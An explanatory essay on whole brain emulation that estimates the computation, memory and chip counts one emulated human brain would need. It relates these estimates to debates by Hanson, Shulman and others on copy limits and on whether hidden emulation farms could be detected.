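# The computing cost of an emulated mind and whether hidden emulation farms could be detected

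## What is a running emulation, and why would anyone need to count copies?

A whole brain emulation (an emulation) is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. To make one, researchers would scan a brain, identify its parts and connections, and have a computer calculate how those parts affect one another from moment to moment. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every statement about human emulations is conditional. Economists and philosophers have written about them for more than thirty years, largely because an emulation would be a file, which people could copy. Several of them expect unchecked copying to cause serious harm, and an obvious response is to limit or register copies. Either rule would work only if enforcers could find undeclared copies.

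### Emulation and simulation

The word comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of another machine. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied it to brains. A simulation, in their usage, matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results. They give a formal version too. Let a system have a state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I and produces outputs O through a function g:

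x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a real brain probably cannot meet this strict test, since even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, which makes small initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

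Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could learn the author's style and opinions and write convincing new entries. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the trace left in the brain, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. A chatbot that talks like a particular person is therefore not an emulation of that person, and we can't infer an emulation's hardware requirements from the chatbot's.

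### Parts, copies and units

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another, and a single neuron may have thousands. A connectome is a complete map of these connections.

The level of detail is the smallest kind of biological part that the model represents. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. At their level 4, each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages, usually by dividing the neuron into compartments, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Single molecules appear at level 10. Participants in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford put the necessary level between 4 and 6, though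 two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll is thin evidence, and later work has not produced firm evidence either. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details matter as unresolved.

Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, finer events make no functional difference. A programmer can ignore the electric currents in a chip for this reason. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. If they do have one, its position largely determines how much hardware is needed, because the computing load climbs steeply as the model gets finer. The minimum standard for a "whole brain" model is also unsettled. The 2025 report sets it at 90% of the neurons, whereas the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli,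 Schons and colleagues, 2025), sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume.

A running copy is an emulation that a computer is currently calculating, with its own changing state. A stored copy is an emulation saved as data that isn't being run. Two running copies started from the same stored copy begin identical, then diverge as their experiences differ. Only running copies need processors and the electricity to power them, so evidence about computing hardware is relevant to running copies but hardly relevant to stored ones.

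A machine running at real-time speed computes one second of brain activity in one second. The nearest thing to a human-scale example is a 2024 run at Fudan University in China, described in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. The researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel) at 1/120 of real-time speed. They covered about five minutes of brain activity, which takes about ten hours to compute at that speed (5 × 120 = 600 minutes). The run was not an emulation, because the team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, about a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

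Engineers usually state computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Memory holds the data a chip is working on, which in an emulation is the state of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. An H100-equivalent is hardware equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, and is used to compare sites that have different chips. For brains of mammalian size, Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips run short before arithmetic does, so a count of H100-equivalents based on FLOP/s alone can be too low.

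### Competition among copies

The economic argument for limits starts from Hanson (1994), *If Uploads Come First*, although Hanson opposes limits. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer (he says "upload", and in later work "em") who receives an offer to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires its wages to cover some minimum standard. She might agree even if the copy must borrow to buy its own hardware. The copy then competes with every other contract lawyer, and wages fall a little. If the new wage still exceeds her minimum, she agrees to another copy. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse, a few who accept can fill the market, and the wage drops towards the lowest that any one of them will take.

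Where does it stop? Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula in words, which one can write as

wage = h + T/n + c

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulated brain, T the cost of training an emulation for the job, n the number of trained copies, and c whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of work. Training that costs a million dollars adds one dollar per copy if a million copies share it. With many copies, then, h dominates. Biological workers also need food and housing, and cannot live on h once it has fallen below the price of those.

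Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, reaches the same equilibrium by starting from hardware costs. As long as emulations earn more than their computers cost to rent, someone makes more of them, which raises the price of computing and lowers wages until the two are equal. Shulman argues that the survivors at that point would be groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group, which he calls superorganisms. Such a group could save one member at a moment of peak alertness, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. It could also try out teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Emulations that cared about their own survival could not match this, and in a tight market even a modest disadvantage would leave them unable to afford their hardware.

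Shulman connects this with a warning by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2004 that unrestrained competition of this kind could remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. If a software change raises output but risks causing insanity or changing values, groups that refuse it lose ground to groups that accept it. Shulman doubts that one country could hold out alone. He thinks an emulation economy might double in weeks, so a country that restricted copying could soon face a much stronger rival that allowed it.

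These are deductions from economic models that assume near-perfect competition, and there are no data that test them directly. Hanson's scenario also assumes that emulations arrive before anyone can write human-level software from scratch. If such software comes first and runs on less hardware, employers would have little reason to run emulated people, and most of the economic motive for a large farm would disappear.

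### Hanson's case for allowing copies

Hanson accepts that wages would fall but thinks most people could still gain. *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) gives his main reason. An economy normally meets diminishing returns because it can build machines faster than it can raise workers, but emulated workers would multiply as fast as factories could make computers, so total wealth would grow quickly. A person who owned shares, property or a stake in the loans that pay for new copies could lose all earning power and still become richer. Hanson compares people who create poor copies of themselves to parents who prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure, and sees no harm in the choice. He adds that delay would make the eventual change more abrupt and more unequal, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime.

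He advises politicians under pressure to tax emulations and copies, and compensate the losers, before they consider a ban. He concedes that political systems have often failed at such bargains. The gains also depend on people having spread their assets in time, which many would not have done. And a tax on copies requires a count of copies just as a ban does, so undeclared copies would remain a problem even on his favourable view.

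The number of copies would also matter for politics. Hanson notes that "one man, one vote" might need substantial change once voters can copy themselves at will. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines whether mass-produced minds could have very strong claims to resources and influence.

### Mistreatment out of sight

The consent in Hanson's argument covers only copies whose originals agreed to be copied. He acknowledged in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy could make millions of duplicates and torture them into slave labour in "various hidden corners".

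Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, treats the same vulnerability as a moral question. In a passage quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022), he points out that anyone with access to the system can erase or alter an emulation, that the emulation may have no control over the hardware it needs to survive, and that others can copy it illicitly without detection. A human captive at least has a body that someone may miss or find. On the related problem of theft, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open development of the technology looks safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot.

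Unlike the economic argument, this one assumes that emulations can suffer. Chomanski reports that the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts this, because he thinks consciousness may depend on the particular biological material of the brain. An emulation without experience could not be tortured, though it would still compete for jobs. Chomanski assumes that the risk deserves attention, but he disputes that the vulnerability of emulations justifies central control. He argues that officials and inspectors are self-interested and ignorant like everyone else, so several competing institutions would protect emulations better than one monopoly. This is a fair objection to a single world register, but competing institutions would also be unable to help a copy they did not suspect existed.

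### Why the size of the hardware matters

Hanson wrote that without a world government, some country would develop emulations anyway, and that even with one, covert copying might continue. Any limit on copying therefore has to deal with covert emulation farms, meaning one or more undeclared sites that run copies. Copying a file may leave no outward sign, but running it takes chips, electricity and cooling, which outsiders may be able to observe or trace.

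Regulators could in principle set a compute threshold, the amount of hardware above which an owner must register or accept monitoring. Whether they could enforce it depends on the detection limit, the facility size below which a given method no longer reliably finds sites. If that limit is D, measured in facility power (all the electricity a site draws), and each copy running at real-time speed adds p to the draw, a single site can run roughly D/p copies without being reliably detected. To use invented numbers, if D is 10 megawatts, a site could hide two copies that need 5 megawatts each, or two thousand that need 5 kilowatts each. The same law would be almost fully effective in the first case but have little effect in the second.

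### Where the science stands

Complete connectomes exist for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. Researchers have imaged the whole brain of the zebrafish larva and are still tracing its wiring. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording neural activity is even further behind than mapping wiring. No team has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and the best worm recordings reach about half.

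Models of these small brains exist, but Schons judges that none contains all the components an emulation needs. A 2024 model of the fly brain from Berkeley reproduced feeding and grooming responses with most of the virtual brain silenced, but it did not learn or fly. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates that full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish would take three to eight years, and a human one a few decades. These estimates come from people who work in the field, and one of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025 report.

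The small models are held back by a lack of biological data, not by computing speed. Schons notes that hardware from the 1980s could already run a network the size of the worm's, but researchers lack the data to set its parameters. This matters for detection because, if human brain data arrive decades from now, the first human emulation will run on the chips of that time. A farm that would fill a large building today might need far less room by then.

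## How much computation does one emulated brain need at each level of detail?

The size of a covert emulation farm depends first on how many operations per second one running copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's totals for a human brain range from 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion) to 10^43. They calculate each total with the same multiplication, so the range comes almost entirely from the level of detail, and nobody yet knows which level an emulation would need.

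### The arithmetic for spiking neurons

To estimate the load, one counts the parts and multiplies:

FLOP/s = parts × state variables per part × operations per variable at each update × updates per second

A state variable is a number that changes as the model runs, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. At each update the computer recalculates it for the next instant.

One of the simplest models that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its only state variable is the voltage V, which incoming current pushes up and which drains back towards a resting value:

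τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a constant that sets how slowly the voltage decays. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and V resets. In a 2004 comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich put the computation needed for each neuron at 5 operations per millisecond of brain time, or 5,000 per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

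The synapses cost far more, because there are so many of them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15), and the most precise count covers only the neocortex, with 164 trillion give or take 17%. Sandberg and Bostrom allow each connection four state variables and ten operations per update, or 2.5 per variable, with a thousand updates per second:

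10^14 × 4 × 2.5 × 1,000 = 10^18 FLOP/s

10^15 × 4 × 2.5 × 1,000 = 10^19 FLOP/s

On these figures, neurons account for less than a thousandth of the total. The number of synapses and the update rate matter much more than which simple neuron model is used. If the exact timing of spikes matters, the minimum is roughly a thousand updates per second, because some synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of two neurons fired first, to within 5 milliseconds. Many programs update every 0.1 milliseconds, which takes ten times as much computation.

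Most of that work goes into updating idle synapses. Human cortical neurons often average only 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest. An event-driven program recalculates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second and ten operations per spike, the synaptic load drops to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect savings of a couple of orders of magnitude or more, though they warn that tracking events can cancel the savings in a large, dense, busy network. Sandberg and Bostrom expected almost no saving over a clock-driven program that already skips idle synapses. They reasoned that a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so an event-driven program must recalculate the neuron about as often as a clock-driven one. The large saving exists only relative to a program that updates every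 synapse at every step.

### The 2008 table

The following figures are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the processing power needed to emulate one human brain in real time. They give no total for the two coarsest levels or for the quantum level.

| Level | What the model adds | Items | Operations per item | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
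| 4. Spiking network | Firing of individual neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 (per millisecond) | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations, gene expression | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
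| 8. Protein complexes | The different states of each protein | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | Every molecule separately | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

In two of the rows, the listed factors do not multiply to the listed total. The spiking row should give 10^19, as calculated above; 10^18 fits a brain with 10^14 synapses. The electrophysiology row's 10^22 would be correct if each compartment took a thousand operations per 0.1-millisecond step, but the listed rate of a thousand per millisecond gives 10^21. An appendix also multiplies 10^15 compartments by 1,200 operations to get 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but the 1,200 is per millisecond, so the result should be 1.2 × 10^21. Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and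 "quite debatable", and they were mainly forecasting dates, where a factor of ten shifts the answer by about five years. For a farm, a factor of ten in computation changes how many copies the same processors can run, for example from a thousand to a hundred.

The step from level 4 to level 5 brings in the physics of the cell membrane. The standard description, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out from the giant axon of the squid, treats the membrane as a capacitor and the ion channels as resistors that open and close:

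C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n measure how far the channels have opened, and each has its own equation, which depends on V. In Izhikevich's comparison, this model takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, compared with 5 for the leaky neuron.

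The equations also hold only for a patch of membrane with a nearly uniform voltage, so a modeller has to divide a branching neuron into compartments and solve the equations in each one. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 compartments per neuron, about one per synapse. They also raise the update rate tenfold because ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds.

Beyond level 5, the computation needed grows mostly because there are more things to track. The metabolome row has ten times as many compartments as level 5, with a hundred substances in each. The proteome row has a thousand substances per compartment, and the next row gives each protein ten possible states, because cells switch proteins on and off by altering them chemically. At level 9 the emulation must also track position, and the time steps shrink to a microsecond. At level 10 they shrink to a millionth of a billionth of a second.

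The figures in the protein rows are probably too high, even for an emulation at that level of detail. They are based on 10,000 updates per second for every substance, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that gene expression takes minutes to hours and would not need such short time steps. If a program could update the protein concentrations once a second, the level 7 load would fall from 10^26 to 10^22. The actual reduction would be smaller because some chemistry in neurons runs faster than a millisecond.

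No farm could run emulations at level 10. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware, but a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. They expect such simulations to supply numbers for coarser models rather than to emulate brains.

### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two reference cases. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses, in which each arriving spike causes a current that rises and fades smoothly. The more complex one uses five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron and Tsodyks–Markram synapses, whose stock of transmitter runs down with use and recovers over the following seconds. They judge that a human brain would need a large cluster in either case, but no larger than xAI's Colossus.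 With its original 100,000 H100 chips, Colossus could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s using 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than those used in most scientific computing.

A rough calculation with their ingredients gives a figure near 10^19 FLOP/s. At ten operations per synapse and their usual step of 0.1 milliseconds, 10^14 synapses need 10^19 and 10^15 synapses need 10^20. The five-compartment neurons add little:

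86 × 10^9 × 5 compartments × 1,200,000 operations per second = 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The 2025 estimate for biophysical neurons requires about 20,000 times less computation than the 2008 estimate of 10^22, although both use the same kind of membrane equations. Modeling each neuron with five compartments instead of 10,000 accounts for a factor of 2,000. Most of the remaining factor of ten comes from counting the operations once per millisecond instead of once per time step.

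Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five compartments often capture how a neuron's cell body and branches interact, but they say highly detailed models could need hundreds. The Blue Brain Project, Henry Markram's attempt to model pieces of mammalian cortex, used hundreds. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes the project's neurons as realistic but criticises its lack of a real wiring diagram. With 300 compartments each, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, still hundreds of times below the 2008 figure.

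Event-driven programs would need less computation. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This looks like the requirement for a program that skips idle synapses.

Real machines, however, have needed more computing power than the equations predict. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-scale cerebellum, with 68 billion simple neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on Japan's K computer. The machine could perform 11.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. A machine of the same kind would therefore need about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s to run it in real time, about 120 times the figure calculated from ten operations per synapse per update and a thousand updates per second. Much of a computer's nominal speed goes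 unused while processors wait for data, so an operator must install more capacity than a theoretical FLOP/s figure suggests.

Neither scenario includes long-term synaptic changes, so, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, the emulation could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a brain model without synaptic change to a severely confused person with amnesia. Even Shulman's single-task copies would have trouble if they couldn't remember how the task began. Both scenarios also leave out glia (non-neuronal brain cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons). The 10^19 figure is therefore closer to a minimum for a clock-driven emulation than to a best guess.

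### Carlsmith's lower figure

A much lower number, 10^15 FLOP/s, often appears in discussions of brains and computers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that this is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to match its performance. These range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also scaled up from artificial systems that can partly reproduce the functions of the retina and visual cortex, and derived an upper bound from the brain's energy budget and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* instead compares how fast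 brains and computers pass signals along the links of a network, and converts the result to between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That conversion assumes that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as computers, an assumption AI Impacts had not investigated.

Carlsmith counts a machine as performing a task if it produces the right outputs for given inputs. His examples include solving a software problem and reviewing a scientific paper, and a machine could do both without working like a brain or having anyone's memories. An emulation also has to reproduce features that don't affect how well a brain writes software but matter a lot to whose brain it is. A good emulation could do everything the original brain could, so enough FLOP/s to emulate a brain is also enough to match its performance. The reverse does not follow, so his estimate doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s would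 be enough to run an emulation.

Carlsmith's figure is limited even for its own purpose. He assumes the machine has all the memory and bandwidth it can use, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates.

### Which level is enough?

Participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop who favoured levels 4 to 6 differed in their reasons. John Fiala, who introduced the scale of levels there, thought level 4 was the lowest that could capture what is specific to an individual brain. He expected that fully capturing the effects of ion channels, protein changes and random synaptic failures would probably require level 6 or finer. Others thought capturing individuality required level 5. Even the two participants who feared that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary expected mature emulations to run mostly at levels 4 and 5, once researchers had learnt what they could leave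 out. The first working emulations could therefore need much more computation than later ones.

Izhikevich's model, which has two state variables, supports the case for simple neurons. By his count, it reproduces 21 features of real firing patterns at 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces 19 at 1,200. The comparison favors the simple model because it covers only current entering the cell body and ignores the branches. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the simple model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond for high accuracy. There is also good evidence that branches combine inputs in ways that a single-point neuron can't reproduce.

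This argument affects the hardware requirement relatively little. If every neuron needed one full Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, 86 billion of them would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, a tenth of the lowest clock-driven estimate for the synapses. The total computation depends much more on how many compartments each neuron needs and how much chemistry must be simulated at each synapse.

The case for molecular detail is strongest for synaptic chemistry, because long-term learning depends on it. Sandberg and Bostrom report that researchers have linked about 200 chemical species to changes in synaptic strength, and that lasting changes require neurons to switch genes on and off. A synapse is so small that it contains only a few copies of some molecules, so random fluctuations matter, and a model that tracks only average concentrations could get the outcome wrong. The philosopher Paul Thagard went further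 in 2002 and argued that single protein molecules might count as computing elements, which led him to estimate 10^23 operations per second.

The opposing view is that evolution built a robust system out of redundant parts. Many of the 200 species may do the same few jobs in parallel, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom think a single weight per synapse is very likely too simple, but that a handful of state variables would cover most of what experimenters observe. They leave open whether an emulation would need the full chemical cascade.

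Suppose learning does depend on molecules, but only at the synapses. Some detailed models of synaptic learning include about 30 substances. At ten operations per substance and a thousand updates per second, 10^14 synapses would need 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and 10^15 would need ten times that. Real reaction equations could easily take a hundred times more operations per substance, which would raise the range to between 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is still far below the 10^25 in the metabolome row, which is based on a hundred substances in each of 10^16 compartments. So even if learning depends on molecules, that alone doesn't mean an emulation needs as much computation as the bottom rows of the table list.

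Carlsmith noticed that experts often differ in where they place the burden of proof. Some want evidence before adding detail to a simple model that has had some success, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before removing anything. Neither group can point to a working emulation of even a small animal. Anyone estimating the size of a farm is therefore left with a range from about 10^17 FLOP/s per copy, with event-driven synapses and a few compartments, to about 10^22, with 10,000 compartments or elaborate synaptic chemistry. A copy would need near 10^25 FLOP/s only if the emulation had to track small molecules throughout every cell.

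### What the worm and the fly could settle

Researchers can test how much detail an emulation needs by modelling a small animal's nervous system at several levels and comparing the results. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building a reference model at the finest practical resolution, then simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changed. Existing computers are powerful enough to do this for the worm. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6 figure works out at 10^14 FLOP/s per human neuron, so the worm's 302 neurons would need about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s even if each were as complex as a human one. The supercomputer El Capitan can do more than fifty times as much. On the same generous assumption, the fly's 140,000 neurons would need about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and El Capitan could run them at roughly an eighth of real-time speed.

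The obstacle is a shortage of biological data. The worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986, yet in 2020 Stephen Larson of the OpenWorm project told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. By 2025, some models reproduced basic worm behaviours in a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation. The Berkeley fly model's feeding and grooming responses are therefore mild evidence that some reflex-like behaviour survives heavy simplification, but they provide little evidence about learning.

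To address the dispute, a team would need wiring, molecular maps and activity recordings from the same animal, a combination that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting. The team could fit level 4, level 5 and level 6 models to part of the recordings, then use light to switch particular neurons on and off in the living animal and see which model predicted the response. The recordings would have to be fast enough to distinguish models that differ in the timing of individual spikes. A current benchmark for the zebrafish larva scores predictions of activity sampled once per second, which is too slow. The team would also need to train the animal before mapping its brain, then check whether the model had the learnt habit and whether further training changed the model as it changes living animals.

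For emulation, the model should also match the animal it was copied from better than it matches others of the species, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for an individual emulation. If a level 4 model behaved like a typical fly but not like the fly it was copied from, that would support low estimates of the kind Carlsmith makes, but it would be evidence against using level 4 to copy people.

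A success would be easier to interpret than a failure. If a spiking model predicted an animal's activity to within the animal's own trial-to-trial variation, and learnt as the animal does, finer detail would be unnecessary for that animal. If the model failed, it might be too coarse, or it might have the right equations but the wrong parameter values, since very different values can produce similar activity in the recordings used for fitting. A successful fly model would be stronger evidence about whether learning requires simulating molecules than about how many compartments a human neuron needs, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complex in shape than a fly's.

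## How many chips would one emulation occupy once memory is counted?

Processors can only work on numbers they can reach quickly, so a machine that runs an emulation needs enough fast memory for the state of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put this at about 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 carries 80 gigabytes, which gives a minimum number of chips for one running copy:

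1,000,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12,500 chips

3,000,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 37,500 chips

Neither figure includes the extra data that long-term learning requires. Adding it brings the count to roughly 37,500 to 62,500 chips, unless programmers can compress the state without damaging it.

### What the memory has to hold

Almost all of the data describes synapses. Each synapse has a strength, and most models also give it a few numbers that record its recent use. These values vary from synapse to synapse and account for much of the difference between one person's brain and another's, so a program can't replace them with an average. Zanichelli and colleagues assume four-byte (32-bit) numbers. With 170 trillion synapses, which is within the range of published counts, 1 to 3 petabytes allows 6 to 18 bytes per synapse, or between one and five numbers. Storing a hundred numbers for each of the 86 billion neurons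 would add only 0.03 petabytes.

Most synapses are idle at any given moment, but storing them on disk would be difficult because most are soon needed again. If neurons fire at random times, once per second on average, about 63% of synapses receive a spike in any given second. The computer would have to fetch most of the brain's state from disk every second, and each piece would have to arrive within milliseconds of the relevant spike. A program could move the synapses of neurons that fire far less often than average to slower memory, but it would have to retrieve them at once when those neurons fired.

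The estimate covers what Zanichelli and colleagues call dynamic state variables. A simulator must also store which neuron each synapse acts on. A four-byte label for each synapse, enough to identify a neuron on the same chip, would add about 0.7 petabytes if the estimate doesn't already include this information.

Memory grows with the level of detail, much as computation does. If each synapse needed 30 chemical concentrations to learn properly, storing those alone would take 20 petabytes, or the memory of about 255,000 H100s. Dividing every neuron into 10,000 compartments, with the four Hodgkin–Huxley variables in each, would take about 14 petabytes, or about 170,000 chips. For tracking small molecules throughout every cell, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^18 concentrations, which would take 50 million chips to store.

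### Why faster processors have not removed the limit

Processors have improved much faster than memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Over a decade, these rates multiply computing speed by about 240, but memory speed by only about 10 and link speed by about 5. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times its memory.

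El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory could hold the state of a human emulation today. The harder problem is reading that memory often enough. An H100 reads its memory at roughly 3 terabytes per second, so one pass through 80 gigabytes takes about 27 milliseconds. A clock-driven program has to make that pass at every 0.1-millisecond step. Chips with their memory full of synapse data would therefore run at least 270 times slower than real time, no matter how fast they did arithmetic. Spreading the same synapses over 270 times as many chips would allow real-time speed but take more than three million H100s.

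The links between chips cause a different kind of delay. A neuron on one chip has synapses on neurons on many other chips, and each of its spikes has to reach them all in time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a network of human size on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The network was split among 294,912 processes, and the average process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others. The average message was 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4.4% of the available bandwidth.

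Programmers have found ways to reduce the problem. Feng and colleagues bundle messages heading in the same direction. A real spike also takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, an average of 76 steps in their model, and they use this delay to send data before the receiving neuron needs it. Some connections have a delay of only one step, however, so those messages can't wait. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, the paper on the Fudan run, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) roughly halved the heaviest traffic between GPUs by choosing carefully which neurons to place together.

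### From 200,000 chips to tens of thousands

Clock-driven arithmetic suggests a larger machine than memory does. Suppose each of the 170 trillion synapses takes eight operations per 0.1-millisecond step, which is enough for simple short-term changes in strength. The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. An H100's general-purpose circuits perform about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers:

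1.4 × 10^19 ÷ 6.7 × 10^13 ≈ 209,000 chips

The 2025 report's comparison with Colossus implies far fewer chips, 14,000 for the same load, because it uses the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, about 10^15 FLOP/s. But the H100 reaches that speed with circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, as AI programs do. A brain's connections are sparse, with each neuron linked to a few thousand of 86 billion others, so a simulation could make little use of those circuits. Processing power remains the main limit unless the program avoids most of the arithmetic.

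An event-driven program does so, but each update takes more work, because the program must calculate how far the synapse has recovered since its last spike. A reasonable allowance is 100 operations. At one spike per second:

170 × 10^12 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 operations = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The neurons still need continuous updating, which takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s with five compartments per neuron. The total equals the full speed of about 8,000 H100s, fewer than the 12,500 that memory requires, so memory capacity sets the minimum for an event-driven emulation. But a program that reached only a tenth of the chips' full speed would need 80,000 of them for arithmetic alone.

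Skipping idle synapses also reduces memory traffic, but bandwidth could still be a constraint. If each spike at a synapse moves 64 bytes in and out of memory, emulating the whole brain would move about 11 petabytes per second. Chips read scattered data far more slowly than continuous data. At 10% to 30% of the H100's nominal bandwidth, this traffic would occupy 12,000 to 36,000 chips, and three times as many if neurons averaged three spikes per second. Bandwidth could therefore require as many chips as capacity does, especially when neurons fire often.

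Learning adds to the state that must be stored. A synapse that can change permanently needs a record of recent activity on both sides, and probably a calcium level and a marker of whether a change has become lasting. Five to seven numbers per synapse would take 3.4 to 4.8 petabytes. Rounding this to 3 to 5 petabytes gives the range of 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

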